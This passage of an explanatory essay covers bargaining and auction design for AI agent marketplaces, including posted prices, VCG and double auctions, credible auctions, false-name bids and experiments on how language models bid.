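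The bicycle sale shows why the four conditions conflict. The protocol can keep the buyer's agent honest by charging it the lowest limit it could have reported and still got the bike, which is the seller's $60. It can keep the seller's agent honest by paying it the highest minimum it could have reported and still made the sale, which is the buyer's $100. This applies the second-price rule from the telephone auction to both sides at once. But the buyer pays $60 and the seller receives $100, so somebody else has to supply the other $40. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, describes the general problem in terms of rents, the profits each side can make from its private information. In a fully efficient protocol, these rents add up to more than the gains from trade.

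The theorem has exceptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's minimum is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's limit is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then works perfectly because it allows the only worthwhile trade. The theorem also assumes that agents lie whenever lying benefits them, and people who talk before bargaining have sometimes exceeded the bound.

### The uniform example

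Economists usually measure the loss in a simple case where v and c are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If 1 stands for $100, the average results are:

| Protocol | They trade when | Total gain | Share of possible gain | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect efficiency | v > c | $16.67 | 100% | – | – |
| Best under the theorem | v ≥ c + 1/4 | $14.06 | 84% | $7.03 | $7.03 |
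| Fixed price of 1/2 | c ≤ 1/2 ≤ v | $12.50 | 75% | $6.25 | $6.25 |
| Seller names (1 + c)/2 | v ≥ (1 + c)/2 | $12.50 | 75% | $8.33 | $4.17 |

These averages include the pairs that don't trade. The totals come from short calculations:

1. Let d be the difference v − c. Small differences are more common than large ones, and a positive difference d has density 1 − d. The full gains are therefore the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.
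2. The best protocol loses every trade with a difference below 1/4. Starting the same integral at 1/4 gives 9/64.
3. At a fixed price of 1/2, each agent says yes half the time, so a quarter of pairs trade. Among those pairs, v averages 3/4 and c averages 1/4, for a gain of 1/2. The total is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.
4. A seller that names its price earns (1 − c)/2 on a sale and makes the sale with the same probability, (1 − c)/2. Its expected gain is (1 − c)²/4, which averages 1/12 over all values of c. The buyer gets half as much, 1/24, so the total is again 1/8.

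The last two protocols are equally efficient, but letting the seller name the price gives it twice the buyer's gain.

The midpoint rule from the first bicycle example, in which both agents submit sealed numbers, can reach the best possible total even though it gives them a reason to lie. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which the seller reports 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer reports 2v/3 + 1/12, where c and v are their limits in hundreds of dollars. With limits of $60 and $100, the agents report $65 and $75 and trade at $70. With limits of $60 and $80, they report $65 and $61.67, so they don't trade and lose a $20 surplus.

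This works only if both agents lie by the right amount, which requires them to agree on how likely each value is and to expect each other to use the same formula. A fixed price achieves 75% instead of 84% but requires no such agreement.

### Why robust rules come down to posted prices

Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, showed that posted prices are essentially the only trading rules that make honesty the best choice for each agent, whatever the other does. The result assumes that the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, and that neither ever ends up worse off than with no deal.

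*Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. Suppose the buyer's report is fixed at $100. If the seller's agent could raise the price by changing its own report and still make the sale, it would. The seller's report therefore can't affect what the seller receives. Likewise, the buyer's report can't affect what the buyer pays. Since the buyer pays what the seller receives, neither report can affect the price. The marketplace may still draw the price at random, as long as the draw doesn't depend on the reports.

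In *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices*, Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021) proved a similar result for bargaining over several goods and quantities, provided the rule involves no randomness. A strategy-proof protocol for a bicycle with optional delivery would therefore be a price list.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) studies traders who think only a limited number of steps ahead about each other. If nobody can observe how many steps a trader takes, only random posted prices ensure that traders lose nothing by reporting honestly. This matters for AI agents because a marketplace can't easily tell how well someone else's agent reasons.

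*Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade* (Schwartz and Wen, 2018) describes a strategy-proof protocol that produces more gains from trade than any posted price by allowing the buyer to pay more than the seller receives. Someone has to take the difference, and a marketplace that kept it would have an incentive to increase it.

### What a fixed price can guarantee

The uniform example is fairly favourable to fixed prices. Worst-case guarantees depend heavily on whether they are for gains from trade or for *welfare*, the value of the item to whoever ends up with it. If the seller with a $60 minimum and the buyer with a $100 limit fail to trade, they get none of the $40 gain but 60% of the possible welfare, since the seller still has a bike worth $60. In the uniform example, a price of 1/2 achieves 75% of the possible gains and 94% of the possible welfare.

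Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* that the best fixed price always secures at least 73.8% of the maximum welfare, and that no higher guarantee is possible. In the hardest cases, the buyer's limit is usually ordinary but very occasionally enormous, while the seller's minimum varies over the ordinary range. A low price then excludes many sellers, and a high one exceeds the buyer's usual limit.

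Fixed prices can't guarantee any constant fraction of the gains from trade. Lin and colleagues calculated how the guarantee shrinks as the possible gains get smaller relative to what the item is worth to the seller, taking averages for both:

| Possible gains relative to the seller's value | Share the best fixed price guarantees |
|---|---|
| Equal | 54% |
| One tenth | 36% |
| One hundredth | 26% |

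Fixed prices are riskiest for goods worth only slightly more to buyers than to sellers. McAfee points out that the total at stake in those markets is also small.

McAfee's guarantee covers many ordinary markets. If the buyer's median limit is above the seller's median minimum, any price between the two medians secures at least half of the gains. This is because the share realised is at least the smaller of the two agents' chances of accepting, and both chances are at least 50% between the medians. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best protocol under Myerson and Satterthwaite's conditions secures at least half of the gains in every market, but its designer has to fit it to the exact probabilities of both agents' values.

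Whoever sets a fixed price also needs some information about those probabilities, but *Fixed-Price Approximations in Bilateral Trade* (2021) shows that a little can be enough. When the buyer's and seller's values come from the same distribution, setting the price at its mean secures about 85% of welfare, and using one randomly drawn value as the price secures 75%. If the two values come from different distributions, one draw guarantees only 50%.

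A take-it-or-leave-it offer has a stronger welfare guarantee when the buyer makes it than when the seller does. Dobzinski and Shaulker report that a buyer's offer always secures at least 63% of the possible welfare. If the offer is too low, the item stays with a seller that values it more than the offer. A seller's offer guarantees no constant fraction. Suppose an item is worthless to its seller, and the chance that the buyer would pay at least $p is 1/p, for prices from $1 to $1,000. Every price in that range brings the seller $1 on average, so the seller loses nothing by asking for $1,000. At that price it would sell once in a thousand attempts and realise an average gain of $1 out of a possible $7.91, whereas a fixed price of $1 would realise the full $7.91.

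Dobzinski and Shaulker improve the buyer's offer by adding a reserve price, the lowest amount the buyer can bid. With the right reserve, this secures at least 74.6% of welfare, slightly more than any fixed price can guarantee. The seller's agent still only has to accept or reject, but the buyer's agent has to guess what the seller will accept. The travel site Priceline used a similar arrangement for hotel rooms and flights in its "Name Your Own Price" service.

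### Why eBay sellers moved away from auctions

A posted price is a take-it-or-leave-it offer from the seller, and most online shops sell this way. Einav, Farronato and colleagues (2016) found in *Auctions versus Posted Prices in Online Markets* that posted prices rose from 21.1% of eBay's sales by value in 2005 to 51.6% in 2009. Early in the internet's history, many observers had expected auctions and haggling to replace posted prices.

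In their model, a seller trades off finding the right price against convenience. An auction helps a seller that doesn't know what buyers will pay, because competing bids push the price up. But bidding is a hassle, which lowers what buyers will pay by an amount λ. Suppose buyers' values are uniform from $0 to $100, λ is $20, and at least two buyers with the same value compete. A seller with a cost of $20 earns $18 on average from an auction and $16 from the best posted price. With a cost of $40, it earns $8 from an auction and $9 from a posted price. The posted price does better at the higher cost because the seller prefers to wait for a buyer who will pay a lot.

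Einav and colleagues tested this on cases where the same seller had listed the same item in both formats. In 2003, auctions brought in 4.7% less than posted prices when the item sold. By 2009 the difference was 16.5%, although auction listings were still more likely to sell. They estimate that the hassle cost roughly doubled over those years, from about 8% to 16% of an item's usual price. Buyers also had better alternatives elsewhere, but the increase in hassle changed sellers' incentives more, especially for distinctive goods such as collectibles. For standard goods such as electronics, the two mattered about equally.

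A change in what people sold explains little of the shift to posted prices, since 25.7 points of the 30.5-point rise in their use occurred within the same types of seller and product. Auctions remained common where the right price was hard to know. In 2009, occasional sellers used posted prices for 13% of their listings, compared with 65% for experienced businesses.

The hassle estimate is indirect. Einav and colleagues suggest that bidding may have become less fun once people had YouTube and Facebook, but they acknowledge that auctions may attract bargain hunters, which would lower prices even if the hassle had not changed.

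### When agents make haggling cheap

An AI agent doesn't get bored with bidding, and Project Deal's agents haggled over goods with a median price of $12. If agents bring the hassle of bidding (λ in Einav and colleagues' model) close to zero, part of the reason for posted prices disappears. At 2003 sale rates, the model implies that reducing hassle by a dollar favours auctions about six times as strongly as a one-dollar increase in the value of buyers' alternatives favours posted prices.

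*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that agents can compare more sellers, which can intensify competition. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to reduce the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to see. Congestion can arise when an offer costs almost nothing to send, because every buyer's agent can then send one to every seller.

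Cheaper messages don't remove the incentive to misstate a limit, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's bound still applies. In the uniform example, the best possible haggling gains a pair of traders only $1.56 more on average than a fixed price of $50. That may not cover the cost of a person's time, but it could easily cover a few calls to a language model. With a poorly chosen fixed price, such as $80, the pair would gain only $8 on average, and haggling could add up to $6.06. Haggling agents are therefore most useful for unusual goods, whose price nobody knows.

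These figures assume that the agents bargain well. Some of the agents that Zhu and colleagues tested overpaid, sold below cost, or got stuck in long negotiations without reaching a deal. An agent that only has to compare a price of $80 with its limit has far fewer ways to go wrong.

### When the posted price is personal

A posted price protects buyers much less if the seller adjusts it to each buyer. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested how much a seller can learn before it names a price. A language model shopped for wireless headphones on behalf of consumers with intended limits from $50 to $500, and talked to a seller's agent for up to four turns. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

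In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer's agent had a description of its consumer, such as a consultant who takes long flights, but no budget. The estimates then tracked the intended limits almost exactly, rising by $100 on average for each extra $100 in the limit. In the other half, the agent had a budget in dollars and instructions to keep it secret, and each extra $100 raised the estimate by only $21. Removing every mention of the consumer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations barely helped to hide the limit, because the agent's questions and its reactions to products still revealed it.

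Individual estimates were typically off by $48, so they were less precise than the averages make them look. Alavi and Nozari also wrote the descriptions to suggest particular price levels, and real customers may signal theirs less clearly. Even so, telling an agent to keep its principal's limit secret can't protect that limit if the agent reveals it simply by shopping as the principal would.

Personalised prices can be very efficient. In the uniform example, a seller that knew every buyer's limit could ask each buyer for exactly that amount whenever it exceeded the seller's own minimum. The pair would realise the full $16.67, which Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out when limits are private, but the seller would get all of it, and the buyer's average gain would fall from $4.17 to zero.

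Real personalised pricing has more mixed effects. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment in which Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra estimated that personalised pricing raised profit by 19% over the best uniform price and reduced consumers' total surplus by 23%. More than 60% of consumers still got a lower price, so a single price for everyone would protect the others but charge that majority more.

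Xie also models what happens when a buyer's agent has a firm cap on what it will pay. Suppose the seller's agent promises to leave the buyer 20% of the item's value, and the buyer's agent insists on 20%. If the seller estimates the value at $110 and the buyer estimates it at $100, the seller asks for $88 and the buyer will pay at most $80. They agree on how to divide the gain, but they don't trade because their estimates differ. Even if the seller proved, cryptographically or otherwise, that it had followed its rule and hadn't secretly charged more, that wouldn't settle whose estimate was right.

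Lawmakers have begun to restrict personalised pricing. On 12 November 2026, New York City's council voted 44 to 5 to bar businesses from using personal data to charge people different prices for the same product (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). The bill allows fines of up to $1,000 per violation and exempts genuine discounts, such as loyalty programmes. Seattle's mayor signed a similar ban in October. In August, the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a milder approach that would require businesses to disclose personalised prices in certain circumstances (*New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill*, 2026).

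A protocol can also limit the harm by requiring the seller to commit to a price before the buyer's agent sends anything. The seller then can't base the price on the conversation, but it can still use data it already has about the buyer. To prevent that too, the validator could require one price for every buyer, or the seller could post its price without learning who is asking.

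## Auctions between AI agents

With one buyer and one seller, honest reporting is always best only if somebody else sets the price. When several buyers want the same bicycle, the losing buyers' bids can set the price. Likewise, the losing sellers' offers can set it when several sellers compete for one buyer, as the telephone carriers did in *Rules of Encounter*. Several buyers and several sellers can trade through a double auction, in which both sides submit prices.

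### Three bids for one bicycle

Suppose three buyers want the same bike and have limits of $40, $65 and $90. In a second-price auction, their agents submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their limits, the buyer with the $90 limit gets the bike for $65 and gains $25.

To see why honesty is best, take the buyer with the $65 limit. Only the highest rival bid matters to it, and there are three cases:

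1. The highest rival bid is below $65, say $40 because the third buyer has stayed away. An honest bid wins and gains $25. Any other bid above $40 gives the same result, and a bid below $40 loses the bike.
2. The highest rival bid is above $65, say $90. An honest bid loses and gains nothing. Any other bid below $90 also loses, and a bid above $90 wins a bike worth $65 for $90.
3. The highest rival bid is exactly $65. The buyer gains nothing whether it wins or loses.

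The same argument works for any limit and any rival bids, so a buyer's agent should bid honestly even against agents that lie or make mistakes.

Unlike the buyers, the seller has a reason to set its reserve price above its true minimum. If buyers' limits are spread evenly from $0 to $100, a seller with a $60 minimum does best with a reserve of $80, the same price it would ask of a single buyer. Some worthwhile sales therefore still fail, even though competition makes the buyers honest. A low reserve is also risky for the seller when few agents bid, because the second-highest limit averages $33 with two bidders and $82 with ten.

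### A lamp and a lock

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, or VCG, extends the second-price auction to several goods. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total declared value, and each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because it took part. In the bicycle auction, the buyer with the $65 limit would have won the bike if the winner had not taken part, so the winner pays $65.

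Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, give an example with two goods. Here they are a bicycle lamp and a lock:

| Bidder | Lamp only | Lock only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $7 | $0 | $7 |
| B | $0 | $0 | $12 |
| C | $0 | $7 | $7 |

The auctioneer gives A the lamp and C the lock, because their total of $14 is more than B's $12. Without A, both goods would go to B, and the other bidders would get $12 of value. With A, they get only C's $7. A therefore pays $12 − $7 = $5, and by the same calculation C also pays $5.

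Honest bidding is still best. A's gain is its own value minus its payment, which is

A's value − (12 − others' value) = (A's value + others' value) − 12.

A's bid can't change the 12, which is what the others could have had without A. The bid can affect only the total in brackets, and the auctioneer already makes that total as large as possible when A bids honestly.

The seller may be less satisfied, since it receives $10 for goods B would have bought for $12. VCG also becomes harder to run with many goods, because 20 goods form more than a million bundles.

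### Many buyers and many sellers

When both sides report honestly under VCG, every worthwhile trade happens, but the market needs a subsidy, such as the $40 in the original bicycle sale. *A dominant strategy double auction* (McAfee, 1992) shows how to avoid the subsidy by giving up at most one worthwhile trade, the least valuable.

Suppose four buyers and four sellers trade identical bicycles. The rule has four steps:

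1. Rank the buyers from the highest limit down and the sellers from the lowest minimum up, and pair them off.

| Pair | Buyer's limit | Seller's minimum | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $40 | $60 |
| 2 | $90 | $55 | $35 |
| 3 | $75 | $70 | $5 |
| 4 | $50 | $85 | None |

2. Find the last pair that could gain from trading, which here is pair 3.
3. Take the midpoint of the next pair's numbers, (50 + 85)/2 = $67.50. If this price suited both members of pair 3, all three pairs would trade at it. But the seller in pair 3 won't go below $70.
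4. Cancel pair 3's trade and use its numbers as the prices. The buyers in pairs 1 and 2 pay $75 each, and their sellers receive $70 each.

The trades produce $95 of the possible $100 in gains, and the marketplace keeps $10 of that $95. If the fourth seller's minimum had been $95, the midpoint would have been $72.50 and all three pairs could have traded.

Cancelling the trade removes the incentive to lie, because no agent that trades sets its own price. If pair 3 traded at the midpoint of its own stated limits, its buyer could lower the price by understating its limit. Under McAfee's rule, that buyer can't profit by lying. It could get a bike by bidding $95, but the price would then be set by the buyer with the $90 limit, so pair 3's buyer would pay $90 for a bike it values at $75.

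The lost trade is the least valuable, so a market with *k* worthwhile trades realises at least 1 − 1/*k* of the possible gains (*The Best of Both Worlds*, 2018). With a hundred trades, that is at least 99%. With one buyer and one seller, the guarantee is zero because the rule cancels their only trade.

But *SBBA* (Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann, 2016) describes a market in which the marketplace keeps almost all the gains from trade. Suppose nine buyers would pay $100 and nine sellers would accept $0, while a tenth buyer would pay $99 and a tenth seller would accept $1. Nine trades go ahead, with buyers paying $99 and sellers receiving $1. The marketplace keeps $882, and the eighteen traders share $18.

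Segal-Halevi and colleagues' alternative uses a single price and leaves nothing for the marketplace. If this price attracts one seller too many, a lottery excludes one. In the four-pair example, the price would be $75, and two of the three cheapest sellers would trade. The traders would gain $80 on average, slightly less than the $85 under McAfee's rule, because the lottery sometimes excludes the cheapest seller. The single price therefore mainly protects against extreme cases.

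Double auctions can also work well without guaranteeing honest bids. In laboratory experiments, the economist Vernon Smith found that prices reliably converged to where supply equals demand, even with a few traders who knew nothing about each other's values. Pennanen (2026) explains this theoretically in *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets*, proving that repeated double auctions in his model can settle only at such an equilibrium. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) simulated repeated trading in electricity markets and found that language models earned more than a simple learning algorithm when conditions differed from those in which the algorithm had learned.

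### An auctioneer that invents bids

The proof for the second-price auction assumes that the auctioneer follows the rules. But an auctioneer that has seen the $90 bid for the bicycle could falsely claim that somebody else bid $89. The winner would then pay $89 instead of $65 and couldn't detect the lie, because a real rival might have bid $89. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auction *credible* if the auctioneer has no incentive to cheat in ways that no single bidder could detect. They cite a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower.

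Akbarpour and Li proved that an auction can't have all three of the following properties if it maximises the seller's expected revenue and charges only the winner:

- Each bidder acts only once, without seeing what the others have done.
- Honest bidding is always best.
- The auction is credible.

A second-price auction takes one round and rewards honest bidding, but it isn't credible, because the auctioneer can raise the price by inventing a rival bid. A first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid, is credible because an invented bid can't raise the price, but it gives buyers a reason to bid below their limits. An ascending auction is credible and rewards honest bidding, but it takes many rounds.

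In an ascending auction, fake bids are risky because the auctioneer doesn't know when the last real buyer will quit. Suppose the reserve is $80 and only one buyer is left at that price, with a limit equally likely to be anywhere from $80 to $100. A seller whose minimum is $60 gains $20 by selling now. A fake bid that pushed the price to $85 would raise the gain to $25, but the buyer would stay only 75% of the time, so the average gain would fall to $18.75. At prices below $80, fake bids would raise the seller's average gain, so the result depends on the seller openly setting the best reserve.

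Buyers may also protect themselves from a dishonest auctioneer by bidding less. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) predicts that buyers who expect the auctioneer to cheat will treat a second-price auction as a first-price one, which would remove the advantage of the second-price rule. Major advertising exchanges eventually switched to first-price auctions, partly because advertisers wanted more transparency. But Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, showed that the revenue-maximising first-price auction isn't credible when the seller's cost is private, whereas an ascending auction can be.

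### Sealed commitments

Cryptography can stop an auctioneer from inventing a bid after it has seen the others. In *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, Ferreira and Weinberg (2020) add a second round to the second-price auction:

1. Each agent combines its bid with a long random number and computes a hash, a short code that depends on both. It sends the hash with a deposit, which commits it to the bid without showing what the bid is.
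2. After all the commitments are in, each agent reveals its bid and random number. Anyone can recompute the hash and check that the bid hasn't changed.
3. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest revealed bid. An agent that refuses to reveal its bid loses its deposit.

The random number is essential. Without it, a computer could try every possible price almost instantly and find the one that matches the hash.

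The auctioneer can still commit to fake bids in advance. It could prepare bids of $75, $89 and $95, wait for the real bidder to reveal $90, and then reveal the first two but not the third. This would raise the price from $65 to $89 and cost the auctioneer one deposit. A deposit of more than $24 would make this unprofitable, provided the auctioneer doesn't get it back. But if a few buyers might value the item enormously, the possible profit from a fake bid may exceed any reasonable deposit. Ferreira and Weinberg's guarantee therefore requires a condition on how buyers' values are distributed. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) removes this condition by combining commitments with an ascending auction, which needs more rounds.

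Commitments also reveal every losing bid to the auctioneer, and they don't stop buyers from agreeing beforehand to bid low. Machine-checked software can calculate the winner correctly but can't verify that a correctly committed bid came from a real buyer.

### One bidder, several names

A buyer can also profit from posing as several buyers. Suppose that in the lamp and lock auction, A now values each item at $7 and both at $14, B still wants only the pair, for $12, and C doesn't bid. If A bids under one name, it wins both items and pays $12. But if it bids $7 for the lamp under one name and $7 for the lock under another, the auctioneer sees the same bids as in the original example. A then pays $5 under each name, or $10 in total, and saves $2.

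Bidding under two names can also increase what A pays. Suppose B would instead pay $6 for either item but has no use for a second one. Under one name, A wins both items and pays $6, the value B would have gotten from one of them. Under two names, each name pays $6, because B would have won an item if that name hadn't bid, so A pays $12 in total. More generally, *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that false names can't help a bidder when the other bidders' combined valuation has diminishing returns, meaning that extra items add less the more they already have. The risk of false-name bidding is therefore highest for goods that people want as a set, such as a flight and a hotel room.

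Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction for several goods can always be efficient while making honest bidding under a single name the best choice. A simple defence is to sell the lamp and lock as one lot in a second-price auction, where extra names can't lower the price. In the original three-bidder example, B would win the lot for $7, and the total value would fall from $14 to $12. In *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (2000), Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara designed a protocol that also resists false names and did better than selling a single lot in simulations, though it doesn't guarantee efficiency either.

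False names are especially easy for software to create. More than 550,000 AI-agent identities had been registered in blockchain-based markets by October 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. The signature in the bicycle schema doesn't prevent false names, because one person can have many keys.

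Sellers can use false names too. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a simulated used-car market, one dishonest principal controlled some of the twelve sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. With nine identities it took only 10–17% of revenue, so the language-model buyers avoided most of its offers. But the buyers became more cautious, and their bids fell from about ten per period when the principal had three identities to six when it had nine.

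### Do language models bid honestly?

An agent has to recognise that bidding honestly is best before it can benefit from doing so, and people often fail to recognise this. In one laboratory experiment with second-price auctions, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value and only 27% matched it. People do much better when the price rises in steps and they only have to say whether to stay in.

The economist Shengwu Li explained this difference in 2017 with the idea of *obvious strategy-proofness*. An auction has this property if, whenever an agent could depart from honest play, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. Suppose a rising price has reached $50 and a buyer has a $90 limit. Quitting gains nothing and staying until $90 can't lose anything, so the buyer can decide to stay without thinking about its rivals. In a sealed-bid auction, an honest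 bid of $90 may gain nothing, while a bid of $80 could gain a lot if the rivals bid low. To see that $80 is no better, the buyer has to realise that an honest bid would gain just as much against the same rivals.

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested whether rising prices also help language models. Three agents competed for an item worth a random whole number of dollars from 0 to 49 to each of them. In one version they submitted sealed bids under the second-price rule. In the other, the price rose by 50 cents at a time, and they chose whether to stay or quit without being told when rivals had left. The table shows how far the average bid, or quitting price, was from the agent's value:

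| Model | Sealed bid | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models did better with a rising price, but the columns aren't perfectly comparable because the winner of a rising-price auction never has to quit. The sealed-bid averages also understate the errors, because overbids and underbids cancel out. Claude's bids were typically about $2 above or below its value.

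Many of the models' written plans were to bid just below their value to keep a profit, which may explain why they underbid. This makes sense in a first-price auction, but GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value on average whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

An agent's instructions also affect how well it bids. When Zhu, Shah and Parkes told the models that their bid determines whether they win and not what they pay, the average error in sealed bids fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Explaining what happens after a winning and a losing bid reduced it to $1.29. Asking the models to think about their rivals raised it from $3.16 to $3.93, and telling them to be risk-averse raised it to $4.71. A principal that tells its agent to be careful with money could therefore make it bid worse.

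*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares models' results with human results reconstructed from published experiments. In one setting, replacing sealed bids with a rising price reduced people's average error from 9.3% to 3.5% of the average correct bid, and GPT-4o's from 10.7% to 0.8%. But people mostly bid too much in the sealed-bid version, while 92% of GPT-4o's clear errors came from bidding too little. Marketplace operators can't assume that models will make the same mistakes as people, even if the same format helps both.

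Newer models hardly need the help. In *Engineering Simplicity*, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made an average error of only three cents on ordinary second-price auctions. But when the instructions described the same payment rule as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to $2.24. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. Many of Sonnet's plans correctly derived the best bid for the wrong format, a first-price auction, where the best bid with three bidders is two thirds of an agent's value. In the bicycle auction, the buyer with the $90 limit would use that formula to bid $60 and lose to an honest bid of $65, wasting $25 of surplus.

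Models given identical instructions can also behave very differently. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) found that the winning bid was truthful in 1 of 30 runs with one small Llama model and in all 30 with another. Newer, stronger models may not make these mistakes, but a marketplace open to anyone's agents will also attract cheap and outdated ones.

A rising price has practical drawbacks. At 50 cents a step, it takes 130 steps to reach $65, and a language model would have to respond at each one. GPT-5-mini didn't complete this procedure in any of Shah and colleagues' runs. Its responses gave the best strategy instead of a decision at each price, so the researchers recorded no bids for it. An ordinary program that has the buyer's limit can stay in until the price reaches it, using very little computation. The same program could submit that limit as a sealed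 bid, so the choice of format matters most when the language model itself does the bidding.

Neither format can correct a wrong limit. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that VCG fails for language models because it assumes each agent has one fixed valuation, while a model's valuation can change with the prompt. I think this is a problem with the agent more than with VCG. If the bicycle is worth $90 to the principal, bidding $90 is still best. But an agent that estimates $90 under one set of instructions and $70 under another may report the wrong number even when it bids honestly.

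## What a fixed list of issues cannot express

An auction can get honest bids and still sell the wrong thing, because agents bid only on the terms that somebody put into the listing. Suppose a bicycle shop buys a wheel from a supplier under a schema whose only issue is price. The schema's designer assumed fast delivery. The shop would accept slow delivery almost as gladly, and it would save the supplier a special trip:

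| | Fast delivery | Slow delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the shop | $100 | $95 |
| Cost to the supplier | $90 | $60 |
| Surplus | $10 | $35 |

Under the schema, the agents can agree on any price from $90 to $100, which leaves them $10 to share. Slow delivery at $75 would have given the shop $20 and the supplier $15, a total of $35, so each would have gained more than that $10.

A second shop values the wheel at $85 with fast delivery and $80 with slow. Fast delivery costs the supplier $90, so no price works, and the two sides lose the $20 surplus that slow delivery would have given them. The message log would look the same if they had nothing to gain from trading. If the marketplace measured efficiency using only the deals its schema allows, it would report a perfect score for both shops.

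### What goes missing

A delivery field with two values would solve both problems and add only one bit to each offer, but it is hard to know that the schema needs one. Some issues are too unusual for any designer to foresee, such as the day out with a dog that two agents arranged in Project Deal.

Other deals depend on future events. Suppose a shop needs a wheel for Friday, when it is worth $100, and a late one is worth $60. The shop thinks the supplier has an even chance of being on time, so it will pay at most $80. The supplier is 90% sure of being on time, but its cost is $85. No fixed price suits both, but a price of $95 with a $40 refund for lateness does. The shop gains $5 whether or not the wheel is late, and the supplier expects to gain

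95 − 0.1 × 40 − 85 = $6.

If the shop's doubts are right, the supplier loses $10 on average, so by offering the refund it risks money on its own confidence. The schema needs a refund field for this, and the parties need a record of the arrival time that both accept.

Even when the list includes every issue, agents that bargain over one issue at a time can miss deals that depend on combinations. The buyer who wanted an electric motor only with its battery would reject each part offered alone. Offers on whole packages can also help agents find out what to trade. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2022) had people bargain over three items, of which about half were worth trading. Some could make offers on any combination, and others only on one item at a time. When bargainers knew the total possible gain but not which items would produce it, those who could offer combinations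 did nearly as well as people with complete information, while those who couldn't did about as badly as people with no information.

Bochet and colleagues explain how package offers can do this. Suppose a company knows that a deal with its supplier could produce $30 million and wants $20 million of it. It can price every package so that its own gain is $20 million. The supplier keeps whatever is left, so it picks the package with the largest total gain. The participants, however, tended to start with single items and turn to packages later, and the researchers warn that an early agreement on the easy items can make a better overall deal harder to reach.

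An explanation can change what the other side wants. In a 1998 example by Simon Parsons, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings, one agent needs a nail to hang a picture. The other has a nail but wants it to hang a mirror. The first agent explains that the second could hang the mirror with a screw and a screwdriver instead, and offers them in exchange for the nail. A higher bid for the nail might have failed, because the second agent didn't know it could hang the mirror without it.

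A question can reveal a trade without changing anyone's preferences. Asking "Would next week do?" would have been worth $25 to the first shop and its supplier. Agents can make test offers instead of asking questions, but only on issues already in the schema.

### Ten issues, ten million contracts

The obvious remedy is a longer list. But ten issues with five options each allow

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

different contracts. An offer that picks one of them carries only 23 bits, so the messages stay small. The difficulty is working out what each contract is worth. A principal who rated one contract per second, without sleeping, would need 113 days.

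Agents avoid most of this work by assuming that preferences have some structure. If the value of a contract is the sum of the values of its parts, the principal needs to supply only 50 numbers, one for each option. Allowing every pair of options from different issues to interact adds 1,125 more. That is too many to ask a person for, although software could estimate some of them from past purchases.

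A *bidding language* gives agents a compact way to state such preferences. Its basic statement is a package with a price, and agents join these statements with XOR, meaning "at most one of these", or OR, meaning "any number of these". The first shop would bid

(wheel, fast: $100) XOR (wheel, slow: $95).

If the agent used OR by mistake, an auctioneer could sell it two wheels for $195. XOR can express any set of values, but it sometimes needs many statements to do so. If a buyer wants ten items and their values add up, XOR needs 1,023 statements, one for every combination, while OR needs ten. The computer scientist Noam Nisan compared these languages in 2000 and also examined mixtures of the two, which can be much shorter than XOR alone.

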